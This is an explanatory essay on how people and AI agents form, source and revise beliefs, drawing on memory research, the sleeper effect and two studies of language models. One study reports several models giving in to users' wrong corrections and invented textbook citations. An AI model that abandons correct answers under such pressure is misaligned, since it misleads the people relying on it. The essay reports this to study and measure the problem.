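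*Processing of veracity cues* found that people who read descriptions of events more often remembered false information as true than the reverse. Still, the stronger claim that nobody can understand a statement without believing it now looks doubtful. People do tend to answer "true" when they forget whether a claim was labeled true or false, which in practice can be about as harmful. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, found that these guesses follow plausibility, while people remember a label better if it clashes with how plausible the statement seems. People are therefore especially likely to accept a plausible falsehood as true later.

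An agent that stores claims without labels has the kind of memory Spinoza's account describes, in which an unchecked claim looks the same as a checked one. According to *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, a memory on Descartes's account can be tagged as true, tagged as false, or untagged. An agent should probably label untagged claims too, for example as "not yet checked". People find uncertainty the hardest status to remember, but a database can store it as easily as any other value.

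### When the existing belief is wrong

Firm knowledge helped the students reject the claim about soap because what they knew was correct. When a listener's beliefs are wrong, coherence checking makes the listener more likely to reject true claims. Richter and colleagues note that people may judge new information by the picture they have already formed of a situation, so false information can persist.

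Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he describes abilities he calls open vigilance, which allow people to accept useful messages as well as reject harmful ones. The most basic is comparing a claim with existing beliefs. Someone with only this ability would learn very little from others, because they would reject anything surprising. People can accept more when they can also recognize good arguments and signs of a reliable source. Mercier therefore expects people to become stubborn when their more sophisticated abilities fail, whereas Gilbert's account predicts that they will become gullible.

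Mercier's view fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that people generally give their own opinions too much weight. It also makes sense when most testimony is true. The imaginary listener in the earlier lie-detection example doubted far more truths than they believed lies, mainly because they heard many more truths than lies. An agent that reads pages written to mislead it could easily have the opposite problem. Mercier's claim is about people dealing with other people, and it may not hold for every channel an agent uses.

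Wrongly rejecting a claim is especially dangerous if an agent deletes whatever it rejects. Suppose the tile shop's agent has inferred that the Lisbon supplier ships in five days, when the true figure is ten. It considers five days 19 times as likely as ten. Then it receives a report of ten days, from a source four times as likely to say this if ten is correct as if five is. The odds in favour of five days fall from 19:1 to 19:4, so the probability of ten days is still only 17%, and the agent can reasonably keep its old belief for now. A second independent report of the same quality would change the odds to 19:16, and a third to 19:64, giving ten days a probability of 77%.

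But if the agent deletes each conflicting report as implausible, it starts again from odds of 19:1 every time and never revises the old figure. It needs to keep a record of the reports it rejects, or at least lower its confidence in the old figure after each one.

The agent should also check the existing belief it compares a new claim against. Michaelian (2012), in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, argues that self-monitoring is fundamental to the reliability of memory. This applies well to an agent whose stored beliefs include its own unconfirmed guesses.

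### Measuring openness and discrimination

A test that presents an agent only with false claims will favour agents that never change their minds. *Correction or Manipulation?*, published in October 2026, avoids this by challenging seven language models with both right and wrong answers. For each model, the researchers selected up to 150 questions that it consistently answered correctly and up to 150 that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed the model towards a wrong answer on the first set and towards the correct answer on the second.

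The user gave no argument. In some conversations the user just disagreed or repeated the answer, and in others the user claimed expertise or cited a textbook without saying what was in it. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the model could not look it up.

Let $H$ be the proportion of cases in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and $F$ the proportion in which it gives in to a user who is wrong. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, turns these into two measures:

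$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The theory assumes that each challenge produces some degree of conviction that the user is right, and that the model gives in when this exceeds a threshold. Conviction varies along one bell curve when the user is right and another of the same width when the user is wrong. The distance between the centres of the two curves, $d'$, measures discrimination. The position of the threshold, $c$, is negative when the model gives in readily and positive when it does not.

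Take an agent with $H = 0.8$ and $F = 0.4$:

$$d' = 0.84 - (-0.25) \approx 1.09, \qquad c = -\frac{0.84 - 0.25}{2} \approx -0.29.$$

A more stubborn agent has $H = 0.4$ and $F = 0.1$:

$$d' = -0.25 - (-1.28) \approx 1.03, \qquad c = -\frac{-0.25 - 1.28}{2} \approx 0.77.$$

The stubborn agent gives in to a mistaken user only a quarter as often as the open agent because it has a higher threshold for accepting any correction. It is no better at telling good corrections from bad ones. Given 100 correct challenges and 100 mistaken ones, it would accept 30 fewer of the mistaken ones than the open agent, but also 40 fewer of the correct ones.

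The stubborn agent may still be the better choice if a false belief does much more harm than a missed correction, or if most challenges are mistaken. But designers should set its threshold for changing a belief according to the harm each kind of error would do, and should not count its stubbornness as better judgement.

The table shows how often, as a percentage, each of the seven models gave in to plain disagreement and to a cited textbook, both when the user was wrong and when the user was right.

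| Model | Disagreement: wrong / right | $d'$ | $c$ | Citation: wrong / right | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
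| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | – | 96% / 98% | – | – |

Llama gave in so often that the researchers could not estimate its discrimination reliably. The disagreement figures include some messages in which the user also claimed an identity, such as being a manager. Without those messages, citations still made five of the seven models more likely to give in: both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models. Citations also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at discriminating. DeepSeek gave in to citations of invented textbooks at least as often as to citations of real ones. More forceful wording added little, and the GPT-6 models were less likely to give in to it.

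The values of $d'$ probably overstate how well the models recognise a good correction. They compare different questions, those the models got wrong and those they got right, and the models may have been less confident in their wrong answers. When the user only asked Ministral 3 14B to double-check, it changed 39% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones. That gives a $d'$ of 0.91, about the same as when the user disagreed and proposed a different answer. Much of the model's apparent ability to recognise good corrections may therefore come from lower confidence in its wrong answers rather than from what the user said.

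### Why a stricter filter is not a better one

Based on their advice about unverified expertise, the researchers also instructed three of the models to recheck their answer but change it only if the recheck or a specific argument supported doing so. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong challenges from 97% to 11%. It also reduced how often Llama accepted correct challenges, from 99% to 38%, so the first result alone would overstate the instruction's benefit.

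GPT-6 Luna changed in a similar way. When the user claimed expertise, its acceptance of wrong challenges fell from 7% to 1% and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 61% to 32%, but it didn't get reliably better at telling the two apart. Ministral 3 3B hardly became more cautious. Only Llama got better at telling correct challenges from wrong ones, mainly when the user cited a textbook, and part of that gain may simply reflect that it no longer accepted almost everything.

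The models did much better when they had a clear signal to check. In a second study, they acted as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama, which had given in to almost any disagreement about an answer. *Correction or Manipulation?* tested only one type of request, with an explicit rule and a trustworthy signal, so the task was easier than judging a disputed fact.

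The same applies to the filter that decides what an agent remembers. Developers can always reduce the number of false entries by making the filter reject more, and this will look like an improvement if they test it only with false claims. They should also test it with true claims, especially ones that correct something already in memory, because a filter that lets in fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones has only become stricter.

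To separate true claims from false ones more reliably, the filter needs evidence such as a source's track record or the parcel carrier's own data. A model can rework a mathematics problem when a user objects to its answer, but it can't work out a supplier's shipping time by reasoning alone. When the agent has no way to check such a claim, it can save it as an unconfirmed report with the name of whoever made it, so that it keeps the claim without accepting it as true.

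## Forgetting where a belief came from

People often remember a claim but forget who made it, and sometimes they forget that anyone made it. In 1911, the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with amnesia who could recall details of a story a few minutes after he had read it to her. She denied that he had read her anything and said the idea had just passed through her mind. Psychologists call this source amnesia. Healthy people have milder versions, which weaken their vigilance. They can't take a speaker's competence or interests into account once they have forgotten who the speaker was.

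### Remembering a fact without its source

To measure source amnesia, psychologists need facts that participants can only have learned in the laboratory but might believe they learned elsewhere. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, invented such facts, telling people, for example, that Bob Hope's father was a fireman or that a nonexistent Alice Reznak was addicted to nicotine. Anyone who later answered "fireman" had almost certainly heard it from an experimenter.

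Their first experiment involved eight patients with severe memory disorders, from causes such as Alzheimer's disease, head injury and encephalitis. Each patient sat facing two experimenters. One asked a question, such as what job Bob Hope's father had, and supplied the answer if the patient didn't know it. After either one or four other questions, one of the experimenters repeated the original question. If the patient now answered correctly, the experimenters asked how they knew.

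Two precautions made the answers easier to interpret. The experimenters mixed in questions about real facts, such as what sport Babe Ruth played, so that "school" or "the newspaper" was sometimes the right source. If a patient guessed an invented answer the first time, the experimenter said it was wrong and gave a different one, so that a lucky guess could not later look like a memory.

Healthy people found this task too easy. Schacter and colleagues therefore read 24 students a long list containing 54 invented facts, then tested half after 20 minutes and the other half after a week. The students tested after a week recalled about as many facts as the patients had, so the researchers could compare the two groups' memory for sources.

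| | Patients, within minutes | Students, after 20 minutes | Students, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 30% | 55% | 31% |
| *For the recalled facts:* | | | |
| Named the right experimenter | 37% | 85% | 58% |
| Named the wrong experimenter | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Named neither experimenter | 39% | 3% | 6% |

Schacter and colleagues use "source amnesia" only for the mistake in the last row and call the one in the row above it "source forgetting". In students, a week's delay tripled source forgetting, but the small increase in source amnesia could have been chance. When patients named neither experimenter, they usually said they had guessed the answer or worked it out, but sometimes they invented a source. One patient remembered the experimenters' made-up claim that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had read it in a newspaper.

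Poor memory in general doesn't seem to explain the patients' source amnesia, since students who remembered the facts equally poorly had far less of it. But the two groups did different tasks, and there were only eight patients. Healthy people might also develop source amnesia after longer delays. As Schacter and colleagues point out, hardly anyone can remember who first told them that George Washington was the first president.

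The students also often confused the experimenters with each other. After a week, when they remembered that an experimenter had told them a fact, they picked the right experimenter only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the tile shop's agent confuses the shop owner with the Lisbon supplier, it will judge the claim by the wrong person's knowledge and interests. If it forgets that anyone made the claim, it won't be able to take the speaker's knowledge and interests into account.

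### How people work out a source

In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay proposed a framework that explains both correct and mistaken memories of sources. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry with the same title that a memory typically has no label showing where it came from, so people infer the kind of source from the features they recall, such as a place, a voice, a colour or what they were thinking. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures might conclude that it was on the radio.

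People can use the same method for reality monitoring, which is telling memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the effort of imagining them. A memory rich in sensory detail therefore seems real. But these differences hold only on average, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so people can apply the rule correctly and still be wrong.

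Most of these judgements are quick, but people can also check them more carefully. In an example from Johnson and Mitchell, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People are more likely to check carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

The framework can fit the earlier evidence that people remember whether a statement was labelled true or false, because the label can be one remembered detail among many, and people can forget it like any other. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* argues that people acquire most of their beliefs without tagging the source and usually work it out afterwards. Even then, the source may be unclear. For example, a person who expects rain after watching a weather report could credit the map, the presenter or their own inference.

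An inferred source can be wrong even when the rest of the memory is accurate. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a witness who had seen Timothy McVeigh rent a van remembered McVeigh being with a stocky man in a blue-and-white cap. The police searched for this second suspect without success. Schacter and Dodson (2001) explain in *Misattribution, false recognition and the sins of memory* that the witness had seen a man of that description in the same shop, but the day after McVeigh's visit.

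People also mistake their own thoughts for things they heard. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream" often claim later that it included "sleep" when it did not. They may have thought of "sleep" while studying the list, or they may remember only what the words had in common. In another experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor and often remembered hearing that he had broken it.

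Knowing more about a subject may not prevent this error. Dodson and Schacter (2002), in *The Cognitive Neuropsychology of False Memories*, describe a study in which experts were more likely than novices to believe they had read something that a story only implied. Experts presumably draw more inferences as they read. A capable language model also draws many inferences from a text, so it could save one as something it had read.

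People who saw a picture with each word on the list were less likely to claim falsely later that the list had included "sleep". Schacter and Dodson think these people expected a genuine memory to include a picture and rejected words that didn't bring one to mind. An agent could similarly refuse to treat a stored sentence as testimony unless the entry shows who said it.

In cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, people mistake someone else's idea for their own. Three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people recall the ideas affect how often this happens. An agent would make the equivalent mistake if it remembered a supplier's sales claim as its own conclusion. It would then have no reason to allow for the supplier's interest in attracting customers.

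Some of these errors begin during learning. Dodson and Schacter explain that a distracted person may not connect the features of an experience, and so may later remember a fact but not the journal it came from. Careful thought can't restore a connection that never formed, but it may help the person make a better guess about the source.

### Guessing the source from plausibility

When people can't remember where a claim came from, they often choose the source that seems most likely to have made it. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed how this can make a label on an untrustworthy message less useful. They had 122 students read 80 claims about invented brands, such as that Beaxen mini pretzels contained only organic ingredients. Half the claims were plausible and half were not. A label above each claim identified it as an advertisement or as a press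 release from an independent product-testing institute. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so plausible claims were no more likely than implausible ones to come from the institute.

The students rated how credible each claim was, from −3 to +3. They then memorised digits for about ten minutes before a surprise test, in which they rated the claims again and tried to remember the labels.

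The labels affected the first ratings as intended. Students rated plausible claims 1.37 on average when they were attributed to the institute and 0.66 when they were labeled as advertisements. Ten minutes later, the averages were 0.91 and 0.64. The gap shrank because the institute's claims lost credibility. This was not a sleeper effect, because the advertisements did not become more credible.

Bell and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Students remembered the labels for between 2% and 37% of the claims they recognised, depending on the label and how plausible the claim was. Otherwise they guessed, and were more likely to guess "advertisement" when the claim was implausible.

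If someone remembers an advertisement's label with probability $d$ and otherwise guesses "advertisement" with probability $a$, the chance that they will credit a recognised advertisement to the institute is

$$(1-d)(1-a).$$

For plausible advertisements, Bell and colleagues estimated $d$ at 0.32. If, for illustration, the students guessed "advertisement" 40% of the time, they would credit 41% of these advertisements to the independent institute. The more plausible an advertisement sounds, the more likely people are to remember it as a test result.

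Such guesses are often sensible outside the laboratory, where unbelievable claims probably come disproportionately from advertisers. But a guessed source can't serve as a separate check on the claim. A person may think "this sounds right, and it came from a testing institute", when they attributed the claim to the institute only because it sounded right. A language model could make the same mistake if someone asked it where an unlabelled note came from, since it can easily produce a plausible answer.

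A second experiment with 111 students added claims without any label. The students rated these about as low as the advertisements, which suggests that they were sceptical of product claims by default. Their memory for sources was again poor, ranging from 0% to 24%. Students in both experiments remembered the untrustworthy source no better than the trustworthy one, although one might expect them to if people only needed to tag what they should disbelieve. They might have remembered more labels if they had expected a test, but people reading a newspaper don't expect one either.

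### Knowing which beliefs one can vouch for

Since people can know facts without remembering how they learned them, psychologists have asked what episodic memory is for. In episodic memory, a person remembers an event as something they experienced. People today can know when and where a crowd stormed the Bastille, and even picture the scene, but they cannot remember it in this sense.

In *Why do we remember?*, Mahr and Csibra (2018) suggest that episodic memory helps people communicate by marking which beliefs they can claim authority for. Someone who says "I saw it happen" takes responsibility for the claim and has something to lose if it is false, which gives listeners a reason to believe them. The tile shop's owner could vouch for the ten days her last order took to arrive, but not for a shipping time she had read on the supplier's website.

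*Enhanced action control as a prior function of episodic memory* (Rau and Botterill, 2018) objects that episodic memory probably served first to improve control over action, and that this function is more important. Remembering how an earlier attempt went can help people do better next time, even when they have nobody to convince. The objection seems reasonable, but Mahr and Csibra's distinction is still useful, because an agent needs to know whether it observed something or only read it, both when deciding what to order and when telling a customer how sure it is.

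### Do language models recognise their own words?

During a conversation, a language model has an advantage over human memory because the software labels which passages the user wrote and which the model wrote. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use these labels to tell their own words from other people's. They tested six models that anyone can download and run: four versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

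In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. It then had to identify whether it had been given the second word or had supplied it.

When asked in the same trial, all six models recognised their own words 100% of the time. This shows little about memory, because the word was still in their context. The models were also biased towards labelling words as their own. In one version of the task, the smaller standard Gemma model correctly identified only 48% of the words it had been given.

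Ranjan and colleagues then added a delay by having the models work through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources, all within one conversation. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, attributing the other 62% to somebody else.

A model that answered "supplied" most of the time would get a similar result without remembering anything, so the difference between 76% and 38% doesn't show that the models remembered supplied words twice as well. For most of the models, $d'$, the discrimination measure from the previous section, was close to 0, so they could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. One version of Gemma misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 was much better, with a $d'$ of 2.01 on the shorter lists and 1.62 on the longer ones.

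People make mistakes in the same direction on similar word pairs, often remembering a word they imagined as one they saw. The causes may be different, because people's memories fade, whereas a model can reread everything in its context window. Ranjan and colleagues left the length of that window at the software's default, so some models may have lost the earliest pairs if the conversation exceeded it. In that case, the test would partly measure how models guess about text they no longer have.

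Telling the models whether each answer was right or wrong didn't reliably help. Average accuracy became about 57% for both kinds of word, but the smaller standard Gemma model began to systematically swap the two sources. Llama 3.3 became more accurate on the shorter lists, but its confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong. Across the six models, confidence after a delay was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a developer could not fix the problem by having an agent save a source only when its confidence is high.

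These models date from 2024 and 2025, and far more capable ones are now available, so 38% is a poor estimate of how often a current agent would recognise its own words. One of the six models discriminated well, but most did not. Size didn't explain the difference, since Llama 4 was the largest but performed much like smaller models on several measures. Word pairs are also much simpler than the documents, tool outputs and conclusions an agent has to keep apart.

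Newer models may well do better, but recent models differed widely in the earlier experiment with two observers, so a particular model may not. Developers can test their own agent by having it write some notes and receive others from a user, then asking it in a later session who wrote each one. They should score both kinds of note, because an agent that attributes every note to the user would get a perfect score on the user's notes alone.

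### When an agent counts its own guess as evidence

Suppose the agent looks at a few past deliveries and concludes that the Lisbon supplier is three times as likely to ship in five days as in ten. It saves "the Lisbon supplier ships in five days". Weeks later, it finds both the delivery records and the note. To decide how much the note should add, let $F$ and $T$ stand for shipping times of five and ten days, $R$ for the records and $N$ for the note:

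$$\frac{P(F \mid R,N)}{P(T \mid R,N)} = \frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(T \mid R)} \times \frac{P(N \mid F,R)}{P(N \mid T,R)}.$$

The agent based its note on the records, so given the same records it would have written the same note whether the true figure was five days or ten. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the odds should stay at 3:1, which is a 75% probability that the true figure is five days.

But if the agent mistakes the note for a report from the owner, it will treat the note as new evidence. If it thinks she is four times as likely to say "five days" when the answer is five as when it is ten, the odds rise from 3:1 to 12:1. If it saves this conclusion and makes the same mistake with the second note, they rise to 48:1. The agent is now 98% sure of something it should consider 75% likely, although it hasn't learned about any new deliveries.

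The mistake also makes the agent harder to correct. Suppose the owner now says that shipping takes ten days, and her report is four times as likely if she is right as if five days is right. Starting from odds of 3:1 for five days, the agent would give ten days a probability of 57% and change its mind, but starting from 48:1, it would give ten days only 8%. It might even reply that she had told it five days.

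If the shop has deleted its delivery records, though, the note may be the only remaining trace of them, and the agent can reasonably use it in their place. It should then count the note once, at the original odds of 3:1. To do this, the agent needs to know that the note was its own inference, what it based that inference on, and how confident it was at the time.

A better model will not solve this problem if the memory holds only a plain sentence. People can sometimes tell where a memory came from by how it feels, because seeing something and imagining it leave different traces. Consolidation tends to remove any such traces from an agent's memory by rewriting a supplier's advertisement, an owner's remark and the agent's own guess in the same neutral style. Even a model that perfectly recognised its own words during a conversation could only guess which of the three sources had produced "the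 Lisbon supplier ships in five days," unless the software had recorded the source separately.

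## The sleeper effect

A listener can notice that a speaker is untrustworthy, discount the message, and still agree with it more a few weeks later. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect, and the reason for the original doubt a discounting cue. If the effect were large and common, vigilance at the time of listening would give only temporary protection. Decades of attempts to produce it, some successful and some not, suggest that it is real but small and depends on particular conditions.

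### From a war film to *Pravda*

During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield studied how a US Army propaganda film changed soldiers' opinions. They questioned soldiers either five days or nine weeks after the film. According to *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), the film's influence was greater after nine weeks. This was surprising, because persuasion usually fades. In their 1949 book, Hovland and his co-authors suggested that some soldiers had distrusted the film's makers at first, then forgot the source of the ideas sooner than the ideas themselves.

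They couldn't test this with a single film from a single source. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) therefore gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. At the end, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others that of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In an earlier survey, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

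Each student read four articles on different topics, two from trustworthy sources and two from untrustworthy ones. The main results come from the 61 students who answered questions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. "Net opinion change" in the table is the percentage of cases in which students moved towards an article's position, minus the percentage in which they moved away.

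| | Trustworthy source | Untrustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly, immediately | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions answered correctly, after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Net opinion change, immediately | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net opinion change, after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, so what they learned from either could still persuade them later. After four weeks, whether they had trusted the source made almost no difference to their opinions.

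But four weeks later, the students could still name the untrustworthy source for 77% of the articles they had agreed with beforehand, and for 55% of the others. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the effect can occur without students forgetting the source, as long as they stop thinking of it when the topic comes up. Someone might answer "*Pravda*" when asked who wrote the article, yet not think of *Pravda* when asked about submarines. Psychologists call this dissociation, as distinct from source amnesia, in which the person can't name the source.

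### A rise or only a smaller fall

In the Yale experiment, agreement with trustworthy sources fell by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with untrustworthy ones rose by 7.4. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the rise alone was significant.

Researchers now distinguish two kinds of sleeper effect. In an absolute effect, people's agreement with a discounted message grows over time, and by more than it does among people who never received the message. In a relative effect, the discounted message merely loses less influence than the same message from a credible source, or agreement with it grows no more than it does among people who never received it.

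The earlier experiment with advertisements and a product-testing institute produced only this relative pattern. A relative effect is less alarming than an absolute one because it can occur without anyone becoming more convinced by a bad source. But people still lose much of the benefit of knowing which source was better.

In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) found that about three-quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves presented the effect as established. Yet no study since 1949 had reported a statistically significant rise over time in agreement with a message from an untrustworthy source. The 1949 result came from only some of the opinion questions, and the study included no rule for predicting which ones would show the effect. *The Sleeper Effect* (Capon and Hulbert, 1973) reviewed the research and concluded that the effect appeared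 only under restrictive conditions.

Gillig and Greenwald ran seven experiments in which a total of 656 people watched videotaped arguments on medical topics, such as a case against routine annual check-ups. In some versions the speaker was a "nature therapist" who generally opposed modern medical techniques, and in others the experimenters warned that the content was not necessarily factual. Ten to fourteen days later, agreement with these messages had not risen. The experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of as little as half a point on the 15-point opinion scale.

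One of the seven did show an increase, but it came from people recovering from their first reaction to the message rather than being persuaded by it. The message recommended huge doses of vitamin C, and it initially made people less favourable to the idea than those who had not heard it. Their opinions then moved part of the way back. Psychologists call the first reaction a boomerang effect.

### What it takes to produce the effect

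In *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect*, Gruder and colleagues (1978) argued that a fair test must meet four conditions. The message must be persuasive on its own, and the discounting cue must completely cancel its influence at first. People must then stop associating the cue with the message in memory, and they must do so while the message still has some influence. Their opinion has little room to rise later if they ignore the cue, and weak or soon-forgotten arguments can't raise it.

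Gruder and colleagues had students read an argument against the four-day working week and underline its main points. The students then read a note saying that the conclusion was false, and rated how trustworthy the source was. The researchers found a sleeper effect only when their conditions for it held.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments on which parts of this procedure mattered. In the first 16, people read many short messages on a computer in one session, such as product reviews from either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports*. They gave their opinion of each product or policy either right after reading about it or several screens later.

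In the first four experiments, the source appeared above the message, and no sleeper effect occurred. The researchers then revealed the source after the message, which produced an effect in one experiment, but a near-exact repeat found almost no effect. Across all 16 experiments, the average effect was 0.065 when the cue came after the message and −0.016 when it came before or with it, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small.

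The last experiment repeated Gruder's procedure and varied the position of the note. Six weeks later, the researchers reached 294 of the 400 students by telephone. Agreement had risen among students who got the note after the full-length argument, with an effect size of 0.30, and had fallen slightly among those who got it first. Only 8.4% of the students correctly recalled the note's content.

Pratkanis and colleagues explained these results by differential decay. On this account, the message pushes opinion one way and the cue pushes it the other way, and the cue's push fades faster. For illustration, suppose that each push loses half its strength at regular intervals. The net change in opinion after $t$ weeks is then

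$$O(t) = M \cdot 2^{-t/h_M} - C \cdot 2^{-t/h_C},$$

where $M$ and $C$ are the initial strengths of the message and the cue, and $h_M$ and $h_C$ are the times in which each loses half its strength.

Suppose a message's effect starts at 10 points and halves every six weeks, while the cue initially cancels all 10 points but its effect halves every two weeks. The net change is 0 at first, 2.9 points after two weeks and 3.8 after six, then falls to 2.3 after twelve. It stays well below the 10 points the message would have gained immediately without the cue, which helps explain why sleeper effects are small. If the cue had initially cancelled only 3 points, the net change would have fallen from 7 points to 4.6 over the first six weeks, with no sleeper effect.

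The timing of the warning matters on this account because people who already distrust a source are more likely to argue with its message as they read. Arguing makes the message less persuasive and ties it more closely to its source in memory. People who are warned afterwards have already absorbed the arguments, and they remember the warning separately and less strongly.

The three explanations can be hard to tell apart. Forgetting means the person has lost the memory of the source, dissociation means the source no longer comes to mind with the claim, and differential decay means the warning has lost its effect, even if the person can still recall it. Kumkale and Albarracín point out that a person who fails to name a source may have lost the memory or may just need a better prompt. The importance of timing favours differential decay, but dissociation could also explain it if a late cue forms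 a weaker link with the message from the start.

### How large the effect is

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They measured the change in agreement between an early and a later test, in standard deviations. Agreement with messages that came with a discounting cue rose by 0.08 on average. It rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so there was no absolute sleeper effect overall. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21, so the overall result was a relative sleeper effect.

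An absolute sleeper effect did appear when the cue came after the message and people were willing and able to think about the arguments. The table shows some of the average changes.

| | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message presented once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Recipients knew little or a moderate amount about the topic | −0.06 | 0.05 |
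| Recipients knew a lot about the topic | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Only the changes of 0.24 and 0.25 clearly differ from zero. A rise of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the group to about where the 60th person out of 100 started. Careful readers are therefore more vulnerable in this one respect, because they take in the arguments well enough to remember them after the warning has faded.

Small samples help explain the long dispute. The typical experiment had 27 people in the group that received a discounting cue, too few to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably. Many failures to find a sleeper effect were therefore weak evidence against it, although the larger series by Gillig and Greenwald was stronger evidence.

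The successes also come from a narrow range of material. Eight of the 11 data sets behind the figure of 0.24 concerned the four-day working week and came from Gruder's experiments or the replication by Pratkanis and colleagues, who warned that this topic might be unusually suitable for producing the effect. Gruder's team found no effect with a message about turning at red lights. Kumkale and Albarracín got similar results when they excluded the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, but their analysis still included Gruder's.

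The kind of cue also seems to matter. Notes declaring a message false produced an average rise of 0.22, while untrustworthy sources produced 0.02. Part of this difference comes from timing, because the notes always followed the message. When an untrustworthy source was also identified after the message, the average rise was 0.09, which could have been chance. There is therefore less support for the familiar account, in which people start to believe a claim after forgetting that it came from an untrustworthy source, than for the one in which they forget a correction.

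Few researchers checked whether people remembered the cue, so Kumkale and Albarracín could use only 11 data sets. In these, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered the cue. That fits all the explanations based on memory, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

The reverse can also happen, when people gradually forget that an argument was weak. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) calls this a sleeper effect for the source. According to the Illinois News Bureau, participants read two advertisements for an invented student political party. One gave strong or weak arguments for the party, and the other presented its candidates as credible or not. In three experiments, Albarracín and colleagues found that weak messages from credible communicators became more persuasive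 over time when people had concentrated on the communicators.

An agent could make the same mistake if it saved "reliable carrier, says five days" but not that the carrier had based its estimate on a single parcel. A good source can make a poorly supported claim look better later, so a memory entry needs to record the quality of the evidence as well as the source.

### How warnings on false news fade

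A warning label on a news story is also a discounting cue. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) tested whether the label's position affects how long it works. Americans read 12 true headlines and three that the researchers had made up. One group had to click through a warning before seeing each false headline, another saw the warning directly below the headline, and the last saw it only after rating the headline's accuracy. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the headlines again without warnings.

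At first, the early warning reduced belief in false headlines by 1.28 points on a five-point scale when the headlines favoured the reader's own party, and by 0.73 points when they favoured the other party, compared with the group that had not yet seen a warning. After two weeks, people who had received the early warning no longer differed reliably from those who had received the late one, though they did slightly better than those who had seen the warning below the headline. On average, participants judged 1.36 of the three false headlines to be true, and the position of the warning did not reliably affect that number.

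About a fifth of the participants also thought they had come across at least one of the invented stories outside the survey. The stories did not exist anywhere else, so this was a source-monitoring error. Belief rose more among these people than among the rest, perhaps because they mistook their memory of the experiment for confirmation from a second source.

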